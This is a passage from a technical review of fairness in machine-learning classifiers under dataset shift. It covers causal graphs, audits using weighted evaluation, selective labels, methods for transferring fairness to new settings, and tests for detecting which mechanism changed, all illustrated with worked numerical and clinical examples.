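An optimal predictor that knows the group always satisfies sufficiency, because its score is each person's actual risk. One that uses only the features satisfies it if the outcome is independent of the group given the features (Y ⟂ A | X), which among these graphs holds only for covariate shift. Under the other shifts, people with the same features can have different risks depending on their group. In the simulated outcome shift, a feature value of −2 implies a 29% risk in one group and 88% in the other, and a predictor that does not know the group has to give everyone with that value a score of 58%. An optimal predictor is certain to satisfy separation only under label shift, and only if it does not use the group, so it is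 never certain to satisfy both criteria.

These results affect how to read audits that compare sensitivity across groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a classifier for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, whose accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across automatically discovered subgroups. Prevalence ranged from 0.08 to 0.61, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy. It may also explain part of the difference in sensitivity, which ranged from 0.10 to 0.98, although the paper treats sensitivity as independent of prevalence. In the label-shift example, the difference in prevalence alone produces sensitivities of 84% and 46% in the two groups when the classifier has access to group membership, and an image may contain that information even if nobody supplies it.

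The area under the ROC curve (AUC) provides stronger evidence. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. In the label-shift example, the AUC within each group is 0.92 for both classifiers. Among the cardiomegaly subgroups, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.89, so something besides prevalence must differ between the subgroups, perhaps how hard the cases are to classify.

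### Weighted evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues suggest comparing each group with the whole population after adjusting the population to resemble the group on one chosen control variable, C. Suppose an auditor asks why the features-only classifier in the label-shift example correctly classifies 90% of the low-prevalence group but only 86% of the whole population. The auditor suspects that a different mix of outcomes explains the gap, so C is the outcome, Y.

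The first step is to estimate, for every record, the probability P(A=a | C) that someone with that value of C belongs to the group in question. The low-prevalence group supplies 1 in 6 of the people who have the condition and 9 in 14 of those who do not. The auditor then weights every record in the population by this probability, including the records of the other group. The weighted population has a prevalence of 10%, just like the group. Its weighted accuracy is

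M_a = 0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.90.

The last step is to subtract this from the group's ordinary accuracy:

T_a = (accuracy in group a) − M_a = 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.

The difference in prevalence therefore explains the whole difference in accuracy. For the classifier that also uses group membership, the same calculation leaves 1.4 points unexplained, because that classifier treats people with the same outcome differently depending on their group. The method also works for measures other than accuracy. Its weights always lie between 0 and 1, whereas some alternatives divide by P(A=a | C), so a few unusual records can dominate the result.

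The procedure also tests conditional independence. If scores and outcomes are independent of the group given C, T_a must be zero, so a clearly non-zero value counts against independence. The procedure tests Y ⟂ A | X when C is X and the classifier uses only X, and it tests sufficiency when C is the score. A zero is weaker evidence for independence, because opposite differences can cancel in an average.

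The right control variable depends on the graph. For a features-only classifier, controlling for X explains the differences under covariate shift, and controlling for Y explains them under label shift. Neither is enough under the other shifts. If the predictor is optimal and takes the group as an input, controlling for its score is enough under all of them. Pfohl et al. (2023) warn in *Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models*, an earlier version of the work, that an unsuitable control variable can give misleading results and that choosing a suitable one requires domain knowledge.

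A bad classifier can pass these tests. Suppose high blood pressure raises the risk of heart disease equally in two groups, but a classifier flags people with low blood pressure instead. Among people with the same blood pressure, it is equally wrong in both groups, so T_a is zero when C is blood pressure. The test cannot distinguish errors that any predictor would make from errors due to a poor fit.

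The test of Y ⟂ A | X is also uninformative when the group can be predicted almost perfectly from the features. P(A=a | X) is then close to 1 for members of the group and close to 0 for everyone else, so the weighted population is almost the same as the group itself and T_a is near zero whatever the causal graph. This is common in medical imaging. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to recognise groups from images and got average AUCs from 0.64, for sex in photographs of the retina, to 0.99, for sex in one set of chest X-rays. For chest X-rays, the AUC was above 0.9 for every group they tried to recognise.

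### Simulations and census records

Pfohl and colleagues simulated the shifts with 50,000 records for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting. Using group membership generally improved predictions, except under covariate shift or when group membership could already be inferred from the features. Models that used it were calibrated in every setting, and the values of T_a generally agreed with the theory. The confidence intervals came from resampling the test records 10,000 times with the weights held fixed, so they don't account for error in estimating the weights.

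They then used California census survey records from 2013–2018, for which the causal graph is unknown. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, using 950,197 records. Among these adults, 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people did. The other task was to predict whether someone on a low income had public health insurance, using 729,432 records. The proportion who had it ranged from 29% among Asian people to 51% among Black people.

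In the insurance task, adding race and ethnicity as inputs improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the other features did not generally explain the differences in performance. This is evidence against Y ⟂ A | X. In the income task, the improvements were smaller and differences in the other features explained more of the differences in performance. Miscalibration appeared minor in both tasks, although insurance models without race and ethnicity as inputs violated sufficiency for nearly all groups.

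In the income task, one violation affected a combined group of American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not fix it, but fitting a separate model for each group did. The group supplied only 8,910 records, less than 1% of the total, and Pfohl and colleagues suspect that the shared model fitted it poorly. That would be a real fault in the model, which an audit should find. Small groups also produce large differences by chance, so Sutariya and Petersen (2025), who present the statistical toolbox *meval* for such audits, call for estimates of uncertainty and corrections for multiple comparisons.

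### Records that enter the data selectively

So far the records have represented the population. If people or institutions decided which cases to record, both group comparisons and independence tests can mislead. Write I=1 for a record that entered the data. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome among recorded people with given features and group are

recorded odds = true odds × P(I=1 | Y=1, X, A) / P(I=1 | Y=0, X, A).

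The last ratio determines the harm. The table shows what is certain to hold in the full population for an optimal model that was trained on the selected records and uses both X and A.

| What inclusion depends on | Calibrated in each group | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| X, A or both | yes | yes |
| Y only | no | yes |
| Y together with X, A or both | no | no |

If inclusion depends only on the features and the group, the ratio is 1 and the model's scores are correct for everyone, though average performance can still differ between the records and the population. Correct scores also require some records of every kind of person. In one simulation, the chance of inclusion fell to zero at feature values of −2.5 and 2.5, so about 31% of one group could never enter the data, and the model had to extrapolate their scores.

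If inclusion in the data depends only on the outcome, the ratio of inclusion rates for people with and without the outcome is the same for everyone. In another simulation, this ratio was two, so a true risk of 50% became an incorrect score of 67% in every group.

Selection into the data is damaging when it depends on both the outcome and the group. In the third simulation, people without the outcome had an 80% chance of inclusion, while people with the outcome had a 50% chance in one group and 25% in the other. Someone with a true risk of 50% then gets a score of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. These scores are perfectly calibrated among the selected records, so the model passes every test of sufficiency that uses those records. Detecting the problem requires outside knowledge of how records entered the data.

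Selection can also create a gap in the data that does not exist in the population. Suppose a classifier flags 72 of every 100 sick people in each of two groups, and only people who get scans enter the data. In one group, doctors order scans for everyone the classifier would flag but for only half of the others. For every 100 sick people in that group, the data then contain 72 who are flagged and 14 who are not, so the true positive rate appears to be 84% instead of 72%.

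Under label shift, X ⟂ A | Y holds in the full population, so any model that uses only X satisfies separation there, however the training records were selected. The supplementary table of Pfohl and colleagues lists separation as uncertain for such a model when inclusion depends on the group, but it still holds in the full population.

In a common form of selection, a decision determines whose outcomes we observe. A lender, for example, sees repayment only for the loans it grants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the people a decision-maker accepts from each group can be equally qualified while the groups as a whole remain unequally qualified. Predicting the missing outcomes allows an estimate for the whole population, but errors in those predictions can amplify bias. If past decisions used only recorded features and group membership, accepted and rejected people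 with the same features and group have the same risk. This may not hold if a loan officer also relied on an unrecorded impression of the applicant.

### A population without unfair pathways

Jones and Glocker propose treating fairness as a problem of dataset shift. An expert draws the causal graph and marks each pathway from group membership as fair or unfair. The recorded data are the source, and the target is a population without any of the unfair pathways, which need not exist. The fairest model is the one that would predict best in the target population.

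Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, give a fuller version of the argument by separating the disease from its recorded label, which Pfohl and colleagues' graphs combine in Y. Groups can then differ in how common the disease is, how it looks, or how doctors label it. If doctors overlook disease in one group, a model that predicts their labels perfectly will miss the same cases.

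Jones and Glocker ran an experiment on this kind of error. In eleven combinations of image dataset and group attribute, they relabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative, trained disease classifiers on the result, and tested them on the original labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly when a classifier could not easily recognise the group from the image (an AUC below 0.9). These models mostly learned the correct rule from the other group. When the group was easier to recognise, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group, because the models could learn a separate, biased rule for it. The original labels stood in for the hypothetical population. The researchers had these labels only because they had introduced the errors themselves, whereas a hospital with biased records usually has no unbiased labels to test against.

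A more basic objection is that deciding which pathways are unfair requires a value judgement, which cannot be derived from a causal graph. Jones and colleagues agree that ethical assumptions are unavoidable, and illustrate this with pairs of cases that look the same in observational data. In one pair, the first case is the earlier example of race and unequal access to healthcare, and the second is the link between age and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Age is a genuine risk factor that a model should use, but they call the pathway through access to healthcare unfair.

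They suggest imagining an unbiased deployment setting and asking whether the pathway would still exist there. This helps with a labelling policy that a hospital has already abandoned. In harder cases the test is circular, because someone must first decide what "unbiased" means. The injustice may also well persist where doctors will use the model. Suppose a disease affects 10% of a group overall but 30% of those who reach a clinic, because members of the group have to wait until they are very ill. A model suited to the hypothetical unbiased population would give a patient with the visible sign from the earlier Bayes' rule example a 47% risk, but the risk for such patients who actually come to the clinic is 77%. The model that is fairest by definition would therefore underestimate the risk to people whom poor access has already harmed.

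The choice also affects which fairness measure to use. Jones and colleagues recommend demographic parity if some pathways are unfair, and measures such as equal true positive rates if all of them are fair. The first recommendation requires care in deciding which pathways to remove. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) points out that pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, is not equally common at all ages, so forcing a model to predict it at equal rates across ages would add errors. Requiring equal true positive rates conflicts with Jones and colleagues' own aim of maximising performance when all pathways are fair, because the most accurate classifier in the label-shift example has true positive rates of 84% and 46% even if the difference in prevalence is entirely biological.

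Pfohl and colleagues also make a value judgement when they assume that accurately predicting the recorded outcome is a fair goal. They say that this assumption needs a justification from outside their analysis. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) introduces the "unfairness tree", which searches for subgroups in which a clinical risk model is miscalibrated, but it advises readers to treat the results as differences in performance and not as unfairness. In the census data, a model that correctly predicts fewer high incomes among Hispanic Californians could help an agency direct support to people who need it. If an employer used the same model to set salaries, its accuracy would help preserve the existing difference in pay.

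## Methods meant to keep a classifier fair after a move

Developers can train a classifier to satisfy a chosen fairness measure in the source. They usually want the measure to hold in the target too, where they may have records without outcomes, or no records at all. Researchers have proposed several methods for this, which differ mainly in which part of the data they assume stays the same and in what information about the target they require.

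### Choosing inputs with a causal graph

Singh and colleagues look for the classifier with the lowest error in the target among those that are fair enough there:

minimise P(f(V)≠Y | S=1), subject to G(f, target) ≤ ε,

where G is the chosen measure, such as the demographic parity gap, and ε is the largest value the developer will accept. They prove that source data alone cannot solve this problem in general. The proof uses their linear model, in which a feature X shifts by an unknown amount γ for one group. The outcome is X + A plus noise in both settings, so X + A is the best predictor in both and has the same error in both. The gap between the groups' average predictions, however, is 2 in the source and |2 + γ| in the target. A developer can therefore know exactly how to predict well in the target and still not know how fair the predictions will be.

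These methods solve the problem by assuming that the inputs V are a separating set and meet the independence condition for the chosen fairness measure. Under these assumptions, both the error at each input and the fairness constraint are stable.

Together, these assumptions are stronger than they look. Suppose A is one of the inputs, as it is in both of the tests below. Under the demographic parity condition, the inputs have the same distribution within each group in both settings, and the separating set ensures that each input carries the same risk. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes within each group is then the same in both settings. The equalized odds condition leads to the same result, because by Bayes' rule

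odds of Y=1 given v = [P(v | Y=1, A) / P(v | Y=0, A)] × (odds of Y=1 in the group).

If the left-hand side and the ratio in brackets stay the same, the outcome rate in the group must also stay the same. So only a demographic shift can affect the chosen inputs. The method handles any other shift by discarding the features that shift affects, which works when a symptom is poorly measured but not when the outcome itself changes.

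The search for inputs starts with an expert drawing a causal graph, with an arrow from S to every mechanism that might change. The developer trains an ordinary classifier on each subset of the features and ranks the subsets by their error on source data. Starting with the most accurate subset, the developer uses d-separation to check whether each one meets both assumptions, and stops at the first that does. The developer then retrains on that subset with the fairness constraint. If no subset qualifies, the procedure returns no classifier. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so Singh and colleagues suggest first removing weak predictors, or starting from the direct causes of the outcome.

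They also advise experts to leave out an arrow only when they have good evidence that it is absent, because a wrongly omitted arrow can lead to a classifier that only appears safe, while an unnecessary one can make the search fail. Without labelled target records, developers can check only the demographic parity condition, so they depend on the graph being correct.

Developers who have unlabelled target records can also use the reweighting mentioned earlier, with the weights

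w(v) = P(V=v | S=1) / P(V=v | S=0).

A developer can estimate this ratio by training a second classifier to tell source records from target records. When A is an input, the second classifier is unnecessary because, by the argument above, the ratio depends only on the group. The developer then needs only the group proportions in the target. If women make up 25% of the source and 40% of the target, each woman's record gets a weight of 1.6 and each man's a weight of 0.8.

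### The worst-case guarantee

Without target data, the developer trains on the unweighted source records. According to a theorem by Singh and colleagues, the resulting classifier has the lowest worst-case error of any fair classifier across all targets that satisfy the two assumptions. The idea is that the discarded features could become pure noise in some target, so a classifier that relies on them could do worse there.

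The theorem covers demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates, but not equalized odds, the measure used in the main experiments. It requires that people's true risks are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, and that every kind of person in the target also appears in the source.

The theorem also appears to need an unstated condition, that the mix of groups stays the same. The proof compares a rival classifier's error in an unfavourable target with the proposed classifier's error in the source, but the proposed classifier may do worse in a target with a different mix. Suppose the features reveal the outcome almost perfectly, 80% of group a and 20% of group b have the outcome, and the classifier must flag both groups at the same rate. If 90% of the source belongs to group a, flagging 80% of each group gives the lowest error. The classifier is then wrong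 for 60% of group b, or 6% of everyone. In a target where 90% of people belong to group b, it is wrong for 54% of everyone. A classifier that flags half of each group is wrong 30% of the time whatever the mix, so its worst case is better. Weighting the source records by the target's group proportions solves the problem, because the method then flags 20% of each group and is wrong for only 6% of people in the target.

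### Two tests with artificial shifts

Singh and colleagues first tested the method on simulated flu records. In the simulation, age group and exposure to the virus affect the risk of flu, and flu affects body temperature. The target differs from the source in its age mix and in how precisely people measure temperature. Because both flu and the environment affect temperature, the search drops it and keeps age group and exposure. The researchers simulated 50 pairs of source and target datasets with 2,000 records each. In the largest shift, the disadvantaged group grew from about half of the records to 94%.

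A classifier that used all the features became less accurate as the shift grew. Dropping temperature kept accuracy steady but made the classifier less fair, probably because it then relied more on age. Training with fairness constraints removed most of this unfairness and reduced accuracy only slightly. Two other methods that adapt only for accuracy were also less fair than the constrained classifier. When the shift was small, dropping temperature was too cautious, because it discarded readings that were still nearly as good as before.

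The second test used intensive care records to predict acute kidney injury a day before it began, with women and men as the groups. The data contained 24,852 hospital stays, 5,137 of them with kidney injury. Singh and colleagues randomly assigned two-thirds of the stays to the source and one-third to the target. They then removed half of the women from the source, which reduced the share of women there from 40% to 25%. In half of the target records, they deleted the result of a blood urea test, one of the best predictors, and filled the gap with an average value.

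The table gives median results in the target over 50 runs. The violation is the largest difference between one sex's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate, among people with the same outcome. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many cases a model finds and how many of its positive predictions are correct. Random guessing would score about 0.21.

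| Inputs | Fairness constraints | Violation | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | no | 0.040 | 0.626 |
| All features | yes | 0.019 | 0.620 |
| All but the urea test | no | 0.037 | 0.651 |
| All but the urea test | yes | 0.019 | 0.645 |

Singh and colleagues report that their method reduced unfairness by 47% for a 0.8% loss in precision-recall area, based on the last two rows. In the second row, fairness constraints without causal selection of features gave the same fairness violation as their method. The causal graph therefore improved only prediction in this test, raising the area from 0.620 to 0.645. Dropping the urea test without adding constraints also made the classifier slightly fairer, the opposite of what happened in the flu simulation.

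Singh and colleagues created both shifts themselves within a single dataset. The random split guaranteed that the source and target were otherwise the same, and the graph marked exactly the mechanisms that the researchers had altered. Neither condition holds in a real move to another hospital. They add that the test cannot separate the benefit of their method from the harm done by filling in missing values with an average, and they planned further tests across hospitals and years.

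### Methods that need no causal graph

Other methods assume a particular kind of shift, so they don't require a causal graph. In *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019) consider developers who borrow data from another setting because outcomes and group membership are hard to observe in their own. Schumann and colleagues measure the distance between two settings by how well a classifier can tell their records apart. Their theorem requires this distance to be small for every combination of group and outcome. For example, women without the disease in the source should resemble women without the disease in the target.

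This is an approximate version of V ⟂ S | Y, A, the condition for equalized odds. It permits changes in each group's size and outcome rate, but not large changes in the characteristics of its sick or healthy members. The method needs some labelled target records because the sick women in the two settings can't be compared without them. In the experiments, fairness transferred in only some cases.

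Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, study the case where a firm knows people's groups in only one of the two settings, often for legal reasons. They assume covariate shift in the narrow sense, meaning that P(Y | X) stays the same, and they need unlabelled target records. They aim to give every group the same average score, which is close to demographic parity.

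If only the source records include the group, the developer first weights them so that their features resemble the target's. The method then changes these weights as little as needed to give every group nearly the same weighted outcome rate, so that a model trained on the weighted records is less likely to score the groups differently. If only the target records include the group, the developer can compare the groups' average scores there directly. The method repeatedly adjusts the source weights and retrains the model to reduce both its prediction errors and the differences in average score.

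Coston and colleagues tested both methods on a 2015 US survey of medical spending. The source was people who earned less than the national median of $21,000, and the target was everyone else. The task was to predict whether a person's annual healthcare costs were above the median. The outcome rate was 3.0 percentage points higher for white men than for black women in the source but 3.4 points lower in the target, which shows how hard it is to correct the target by balancing the source. A second test used data modelled on a real lender's to study loans from a mobile money provider expanding from one East African country to another. Moving a classifier without correction sometimes made it fairer and sometimes less fair, and the new methods improved the fairness measures in either case.

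The central assumption, that P(Y | X) stays the same, is doubtful in the medical test because it requires people with the same recorded features to be equally likely to have high medical costs whether they earn $15,000 or $50,000. *Robust Fairness Under Covariate Shift* (2021) also depends on this assumption. It uses robust optimisation, which means choosing the classifier that does best under the worst conditions the assumptions allow.

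Slack, Friedler and Givental (2020) propose a warning system in *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML*. According to Singh and colleagues, it flags models that may become unfair when the average values of features shift, and the work assumes access to some labelled target data. Shifts in averages do not include changes like the one in the flu simulation, where worse measurement made temperature readings noisier without changing their average.

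*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* instead changes how the model learns. Consistency means giving the same answer to slightly altered versions of an input. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, training encourages similar consistency in every group and gives more weight to groups with more errors. The aim is similar accuracy across groups in the target. This is plausible if the target differs from the source in much the same way as the altered inputs differ from the originals.

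### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Asiaee and Aryan (2026) offer a method for restoring demographic parity after each group's prevalence changes. It needs unlabelled target records that include each person's group, and assumes that within each group, the distribution of features has not changed among the sick or among the healthy.

The first step is to estimate the new prevalence. Rearranging the formula for the positive rate gives

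prevalence = (positive rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

In the earlier example, the classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. If it flags 45% of group b in the target, that group's prevalence in the target must be (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 50%.

The next step corrects the scores for the change in each group's prevalence. If a group's prevalence rises from 20% to 50%, its odds of disease rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the method multiplies every member's odds by four. A score of 20% becomes 50%, and a score of 50% becomes 80%. Finally, the developer sets a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same positive rate, and picks the common rate with the lowest estimated error. The developer can estimate this error without target outcomes, because the error rates come from the source and the prevalence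 comes from the first step.

In a simulation, prevalence rose from 30% to 50% in one group and fell from 50% to 30% in the other. The unadjusted classifier had a demographic parity gap of 0.106 in the target. The method reduced the gap to 0.020 but lowered accuracy by about 2%. Setting the thresholds without correcting the scores worked almost as well, with a gap of 0.023, because the correction does not change the order of people within a group. Flagging the top 30% of each group therefore picks out the same people with or without it.

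In the resampled census data, the method reduced the earlier gaps of 0.149 and 0.216 to 0.004 and 0.006. When the prevalences were 0.15 and 0.40, it reduced the gap from 0.189 to 0.013, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. Equalizing positive rates also worsens equalized odds. In the simulation, the equalized odds gap rose from 0.029 to about 0.15, although equalized odds would have carried over without any adjustment.

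### Bounds for shifts of limited size

Chen and colleagues leave the classifier alone and ask how unfair it could become if the shift stays within a stated limit. For two groups, a and b, and label shift in the narrow sense, their bound on the demographic parity gap is

gap in target ≤ gap in source + B_a × |TPR_a − FPR_a| + B_b × |TPR_b − FPR_b|,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and B is the largest change in a group's outcome rate that one wants to guard against. Each product is the most that the group's positive rate can change, and in the worst case the two changes pull the groups apart.

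In the numerical example, prevalence rises by 30 percentage points in group b and stays the same in group a. The bound is 0 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which equals the actual gap. If prevalence rose by 30 points in both groups, the bound would be 0.42, but the actual gap would be zero. The bound does not account for the direction of each change, so it is loose when prevalence moves in the same direction in both groups. It is higher for classifiers that are better at telling sick people from healthy ones.

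For covariate shift in the narrow sense, another bound limits the change in a group's positive rate, r, to

√(r(1 − r) × variance of w),

where w is the ratio of how common a person's features are within the group in the target and in the source. The change in the rate is the covariance between this ratio and the prediction, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. Suppose borderline test results rise from 10% to 50% of older patients, and a classifier flags exactly those patients. The ratio is 5 for borderline results and 5/9 for clear ones, and the bound comes to 40 percentage points, which is the actual change. A classifier that ignored the test would have the same bound if it flagged 10% of patients, although the shift might not affect it at all.

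Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on 1,599,229 US census survey records from 2014–2018. They trained classifiers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with women and men as the groups. Some tests applied a classifier trained on one state's data to another state in the same year, and others applied a classifier trained on a state's 2014 data to the same state in 2018. A statistical test suggested that states differed mostly in features, especially race, whereas years differed mostly in income. Rising wages may partly explain the difference between years, since more people pass the fixed $50,000 threshold as pay goes up.

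They therefore applied the covariate-shift bound to moves between states and the label-shift bound to moves between years. Between years, the label-shift bound exceeded the actual change in the demographic parity gap but was of the same order of magnitude. Between states, the demographic parity bound was useful only for some of the thresholds they tried. The bounds were informative even though their assumptions held only approximately. But someone adopting such a classifier in 2014 would have had to guess how much incomes would change by 2018.

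### Newer methods and benchmarks

The method by Singh and colleagues relies on an expert's causal graph, which is its weak point. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) instead uses labelled data from several environments. Its method learns a new representation of the features and considers three possible causal structures. If the outcome causes the features, the representation should be independent of the environment given the outcome. If the features cause the outcome, the outcome should be independent of the environment given the representation. If a hidden factor affects both the outcome and some of the outcome's effects, the representation should be unconditionally independent of the environment.

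Imposing the wrong condition discards useful information, so the method measures how badly the data violate each condition and picks one that the model can satisfy while still predicting well. It recovered the true structure in simulated data and achieved high accuracy on image benchmarks. But its conditions do not involve A, so they do not guarantee any of the fairness measures. A representation could satisfy them across the whole population because opposite changes in two groups cancel out.

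*When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) examines when a remedy for one problem should also work for another, such as a remedy for unfairness that also protects against shift. On pairs of problems that are equivalent under its theory, accuracy in the worst-off group differed by less than 3%. Developers might therefore not need to invent a new method for each problem, although accuracy in the worst-off group can rise while the gap between groups widens.

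The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) groups existing methods into six common approaches and lists public datasets for testing them. *Face4FairShifts* (2025) adds a large dataset of face images in several visual styles. Its features vary more between styles than those of the other datasets it was compared with. However, its comparison of five fairness methods pools all the styles, so the results do not show whether the methods keep a classifier fair when it moves from one style to another.

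### Searching for cases where common advice fails

Developers often rely on general advice for making classifiers fair, such as removing group membership from the inputs or setting a separate threshold for each group. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such advice still works when the data change slightly in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*. They retrained the classifier on each new dataset, so they did not test whether a fixed classifier stays fair after a move.

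The researchers began with six public datasets, on subjects such as income, reoffending and heart disease. An algorithm inferred a causal graph from each one but could not settle the direction of every arrow. In the income data, for example, the arrow between sex and occupation could point either way. The researchers built 1,000 causal models for each possible graph, used them to generate artificial datasets, and rejected records that were too unlike the originals. They then searched for two similar datasets in which the same advice had different effects on the gap in true positive rates. The search usually found such a pair in about five minutes.

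One test on the income data removed features other than sex. When the arrow ran from sex to occupation, removing hours worked and marital status raised the gap by 15 percentage points. When the arrow was reversed, removing features lowered the gap in every case tested. Of the two methods tested that adjust a trained classifier's decisions, setting thresholds by group gave consistent results in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and learning algorithm, and a method based on calibrated scores did so in 2 of 15.

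In further tests, Monjezi and colleagues added a label shift, the only kind of dataset shift they simulated. On the heart disease data, a standard feature-selection method raised the gap by 16 points in one artificial dataset and lowered it by 6 in another. The causal models for the two datasets had the same arrows and differed only in the strength of the effects.

These results show that contradictions exist, but not how common they are, because the search looks for the worst cases. The causal models also assume linear effects and no hidden common causes, and the original heart disease dataset has only 297 records. The printed formula for the true positive rate divides by everyone in the group instead of only those with the outcome. If the software does the same, a change in prevalence alone would change the gap, which would make the label-shift results hard to interpret.

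### When several things change at once

Some compound shifts are manageable. Both tests by Singh and colleagues combined a new mix of groups with a change in one measurement, and the method worked because the classifier did not need that measurement. *Learning Fair Invariant Representations under Covariate and Correlation Shifts Simultaneously* (2024) also addresses two kinds of shift together. But most of these methods correct for one change by assuming that another part of the data stays the same, and a compound shift can change that part too.

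In one target in the numerical example, the disease had become more common in group b and the device had become worse at detecting it. Prevalence was 50%, the true positive rate was 60%, and the classifier flagged 35% of the group. The method of Asiaee and Aryan would assume that the true positive rate was still 80% and estimate prevalence at 0.25/0.70, or 36%. It would estimate the classifier's accuracy for group b at 86%, when it was 75%. It would also treat the two groups' true positive rates as equal, when they differed by 20 percentage points.

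The other methods fail in the same target for related reasons. Sick members of group b no longer look the same as in the source, which breaks the condition that Schumann and colleagues require. The same features now correspond to a different risk, so the weights that Coston and colleagues use no longer correct the source properly. The causal search by Singh and colleagues finds no suitable inputs and returns no classifier, which at least alerts the developer to the problem.

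We also cannot simply add Chen and colleagues' bounds for label shift and covariate shift. If we treat the label shift as happening first, the covariate shift bound requires the classifier's positive rates in an intermediate population that nobody has observed.

More unlabelled records would not necessarily help. If developers see only how many people the classifier flags, a flag rate of 35% in group b fits both a prevalence of 36% with the old device and a prevalence of 50% with the worse one. Outcomes for a random sample of 100 members of the group would usually distinguish the two cases, because about 36 would be sick in the first and about 50 in the second.

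## Finding out what changed between two settings

Each of these methods assumes that some part of the data stays the same, so choosing among them requires knowing what has changed. A causal graph lists the possible changes, but only records from both settings can show which happened. Schrouff and colleagues devised a statistical test for each possible arrow from S. The tests need a causal graph and a fairly small labelled sample from the target. Other researchers developed attribution methods, which estimate how much each change contributed to a drop in performance.

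### Testing one arrow at a time

The analyst first draws a causal graph of the recorded variables, leaving out S. For each variable U, the analyst tests the null hypothesis that its mechanism, P(U | pa(U)), is the same in both settings, and adds an arrow from S to U if the test rejects it. In the skin-condition graph, age and sex have no parents, so it is enough to compare their distributions in the two sets of patients. The test for the condition must compare people of the same age and sex, and the test for the image must compare people who also have the same condition.

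Exact matching is impractical when a variable has many parents, so the method uses weights. Let z be a value of the parents and π any distribution over such values. If the null hypothesis is true, U has the same average in both settings at every z, so averaging over π also gives the same result in both:

Σ_z π(z) E[U | z, S=0] = Σ_z π(z) E[U | z, S=1].

Neither setting's records follow π, but weighting can make them do so. Each side of the equation equals a weighted average of the recorded values, E[w_s(z) × U | S=s], with the weights

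w_s(z) = π(z) / P(z | S=s).

In their supplement, Schrouff and colleagues describe π as uniform, which would make every combination of parent values count equally. But the weights they calculate are 1/P(S=s | z), where the probability comes from a classifier trained to tell source from target using only the parents. By Bayes' rule,

1 / P(S=s | z) = P(z) / [P(z | S=s) × P(S=s)].

P(S=s) is the same for every record in a setting, so it cancels when the weights are scaled to average 1. This leaves the formula for w_s with π(z) = P(z), the frequency of z in the pooled records. The weights therefore match both settings to the pooled population, not to a uniform one. The test is still valid because the argument holds for any π. The pooled population may be the better choice, since a uniform one would give a handful of patients with a rare combination of traits as much influence as thousands with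 a common one.

The analyst uses part of each dataset to train the classifier and the rest to compare the weighted means with a t-test. The analyst repeats the comparison on 100 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the records, and combines the 100 results into one p-value. If U has several components, such as 27 skin conditions, each is tested separately. A Bonferroni correction then divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of any false alarm.

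Images and long medical records have too many components for this, so Schrouff and colleagues train a model on source data to predict Y from X and compare its outputs in the two settings. If the images have the same distribution given their parents in both settings, so does any summary of them, including the model's outputs. But the summary can have the same distribution even when the images differ. For instance, the comparison would miss a camera change that affects only the background if the model's outputs don't depend on the background. Such misses don't matter in a fairness audit if the summary is the output of the audited classifier, since a change that doesn't affect those outputs cannot alter a fairness gap.

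### A worked example

Suppose two sites each supply 1,000 patients. Site 0 has 750 young patients and 250 old ones, and site 1 has 250 young and 750 old. Site 0 has three-quarters of all the young patients and a quarter of the old ones, so each young patient there gets a weight of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each old patient gets 1/0.25, or 4. At site 1 the weights are swapped. After weighting, young and old patients count equally at both sites.

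| | Site 0 | Site 1, same disease rates | Site 1, more disease in the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in the young | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Prevalence in the old | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Raw prevalence | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| Balanced prevalence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

In the second column, raw prevalence is 10 points higher at site 1, but the difference disappears after balancing on age. The sites differ only in their age mix, and there is no evidence of a label shift. In the third column, a 5-point difference remains after balancing. Age cannot explain it, so it is evidence of an arrow from S to Y.

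The size of the remaining difference depends on how many records each site supplies. If site 0 had supplied 3,000 patients with the same age mix, 62.5% of the pooled population would be young. Balanced prevalence would still be 0.175 at both sites when the disease rates were the same. With more disease in the old, it would be 0.175 at one site and 0.2125 at the other, a difference of 3.75 percentage points instead of 5.

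Some weights can become very large. Schrouff and colleagues found that this made the results erratic, especially with boosted decision trees as the classifier, so they capped the weights at 10, a limit they call arbitrary. A cap can itself produce a false alarm. Suppose 95% of patients at site 0 and 5% at site 1 are young, and disease rates within each age group are the same at both sites. Patients in the rarer age group at each site need a weight of 20. With the cap at 10, balanced prevalence is 0.167 at site 0 and 0.233 at site 1, when both should be 0.20. If one site had no young patients, no weights could balance the two sites.

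### How well the test works

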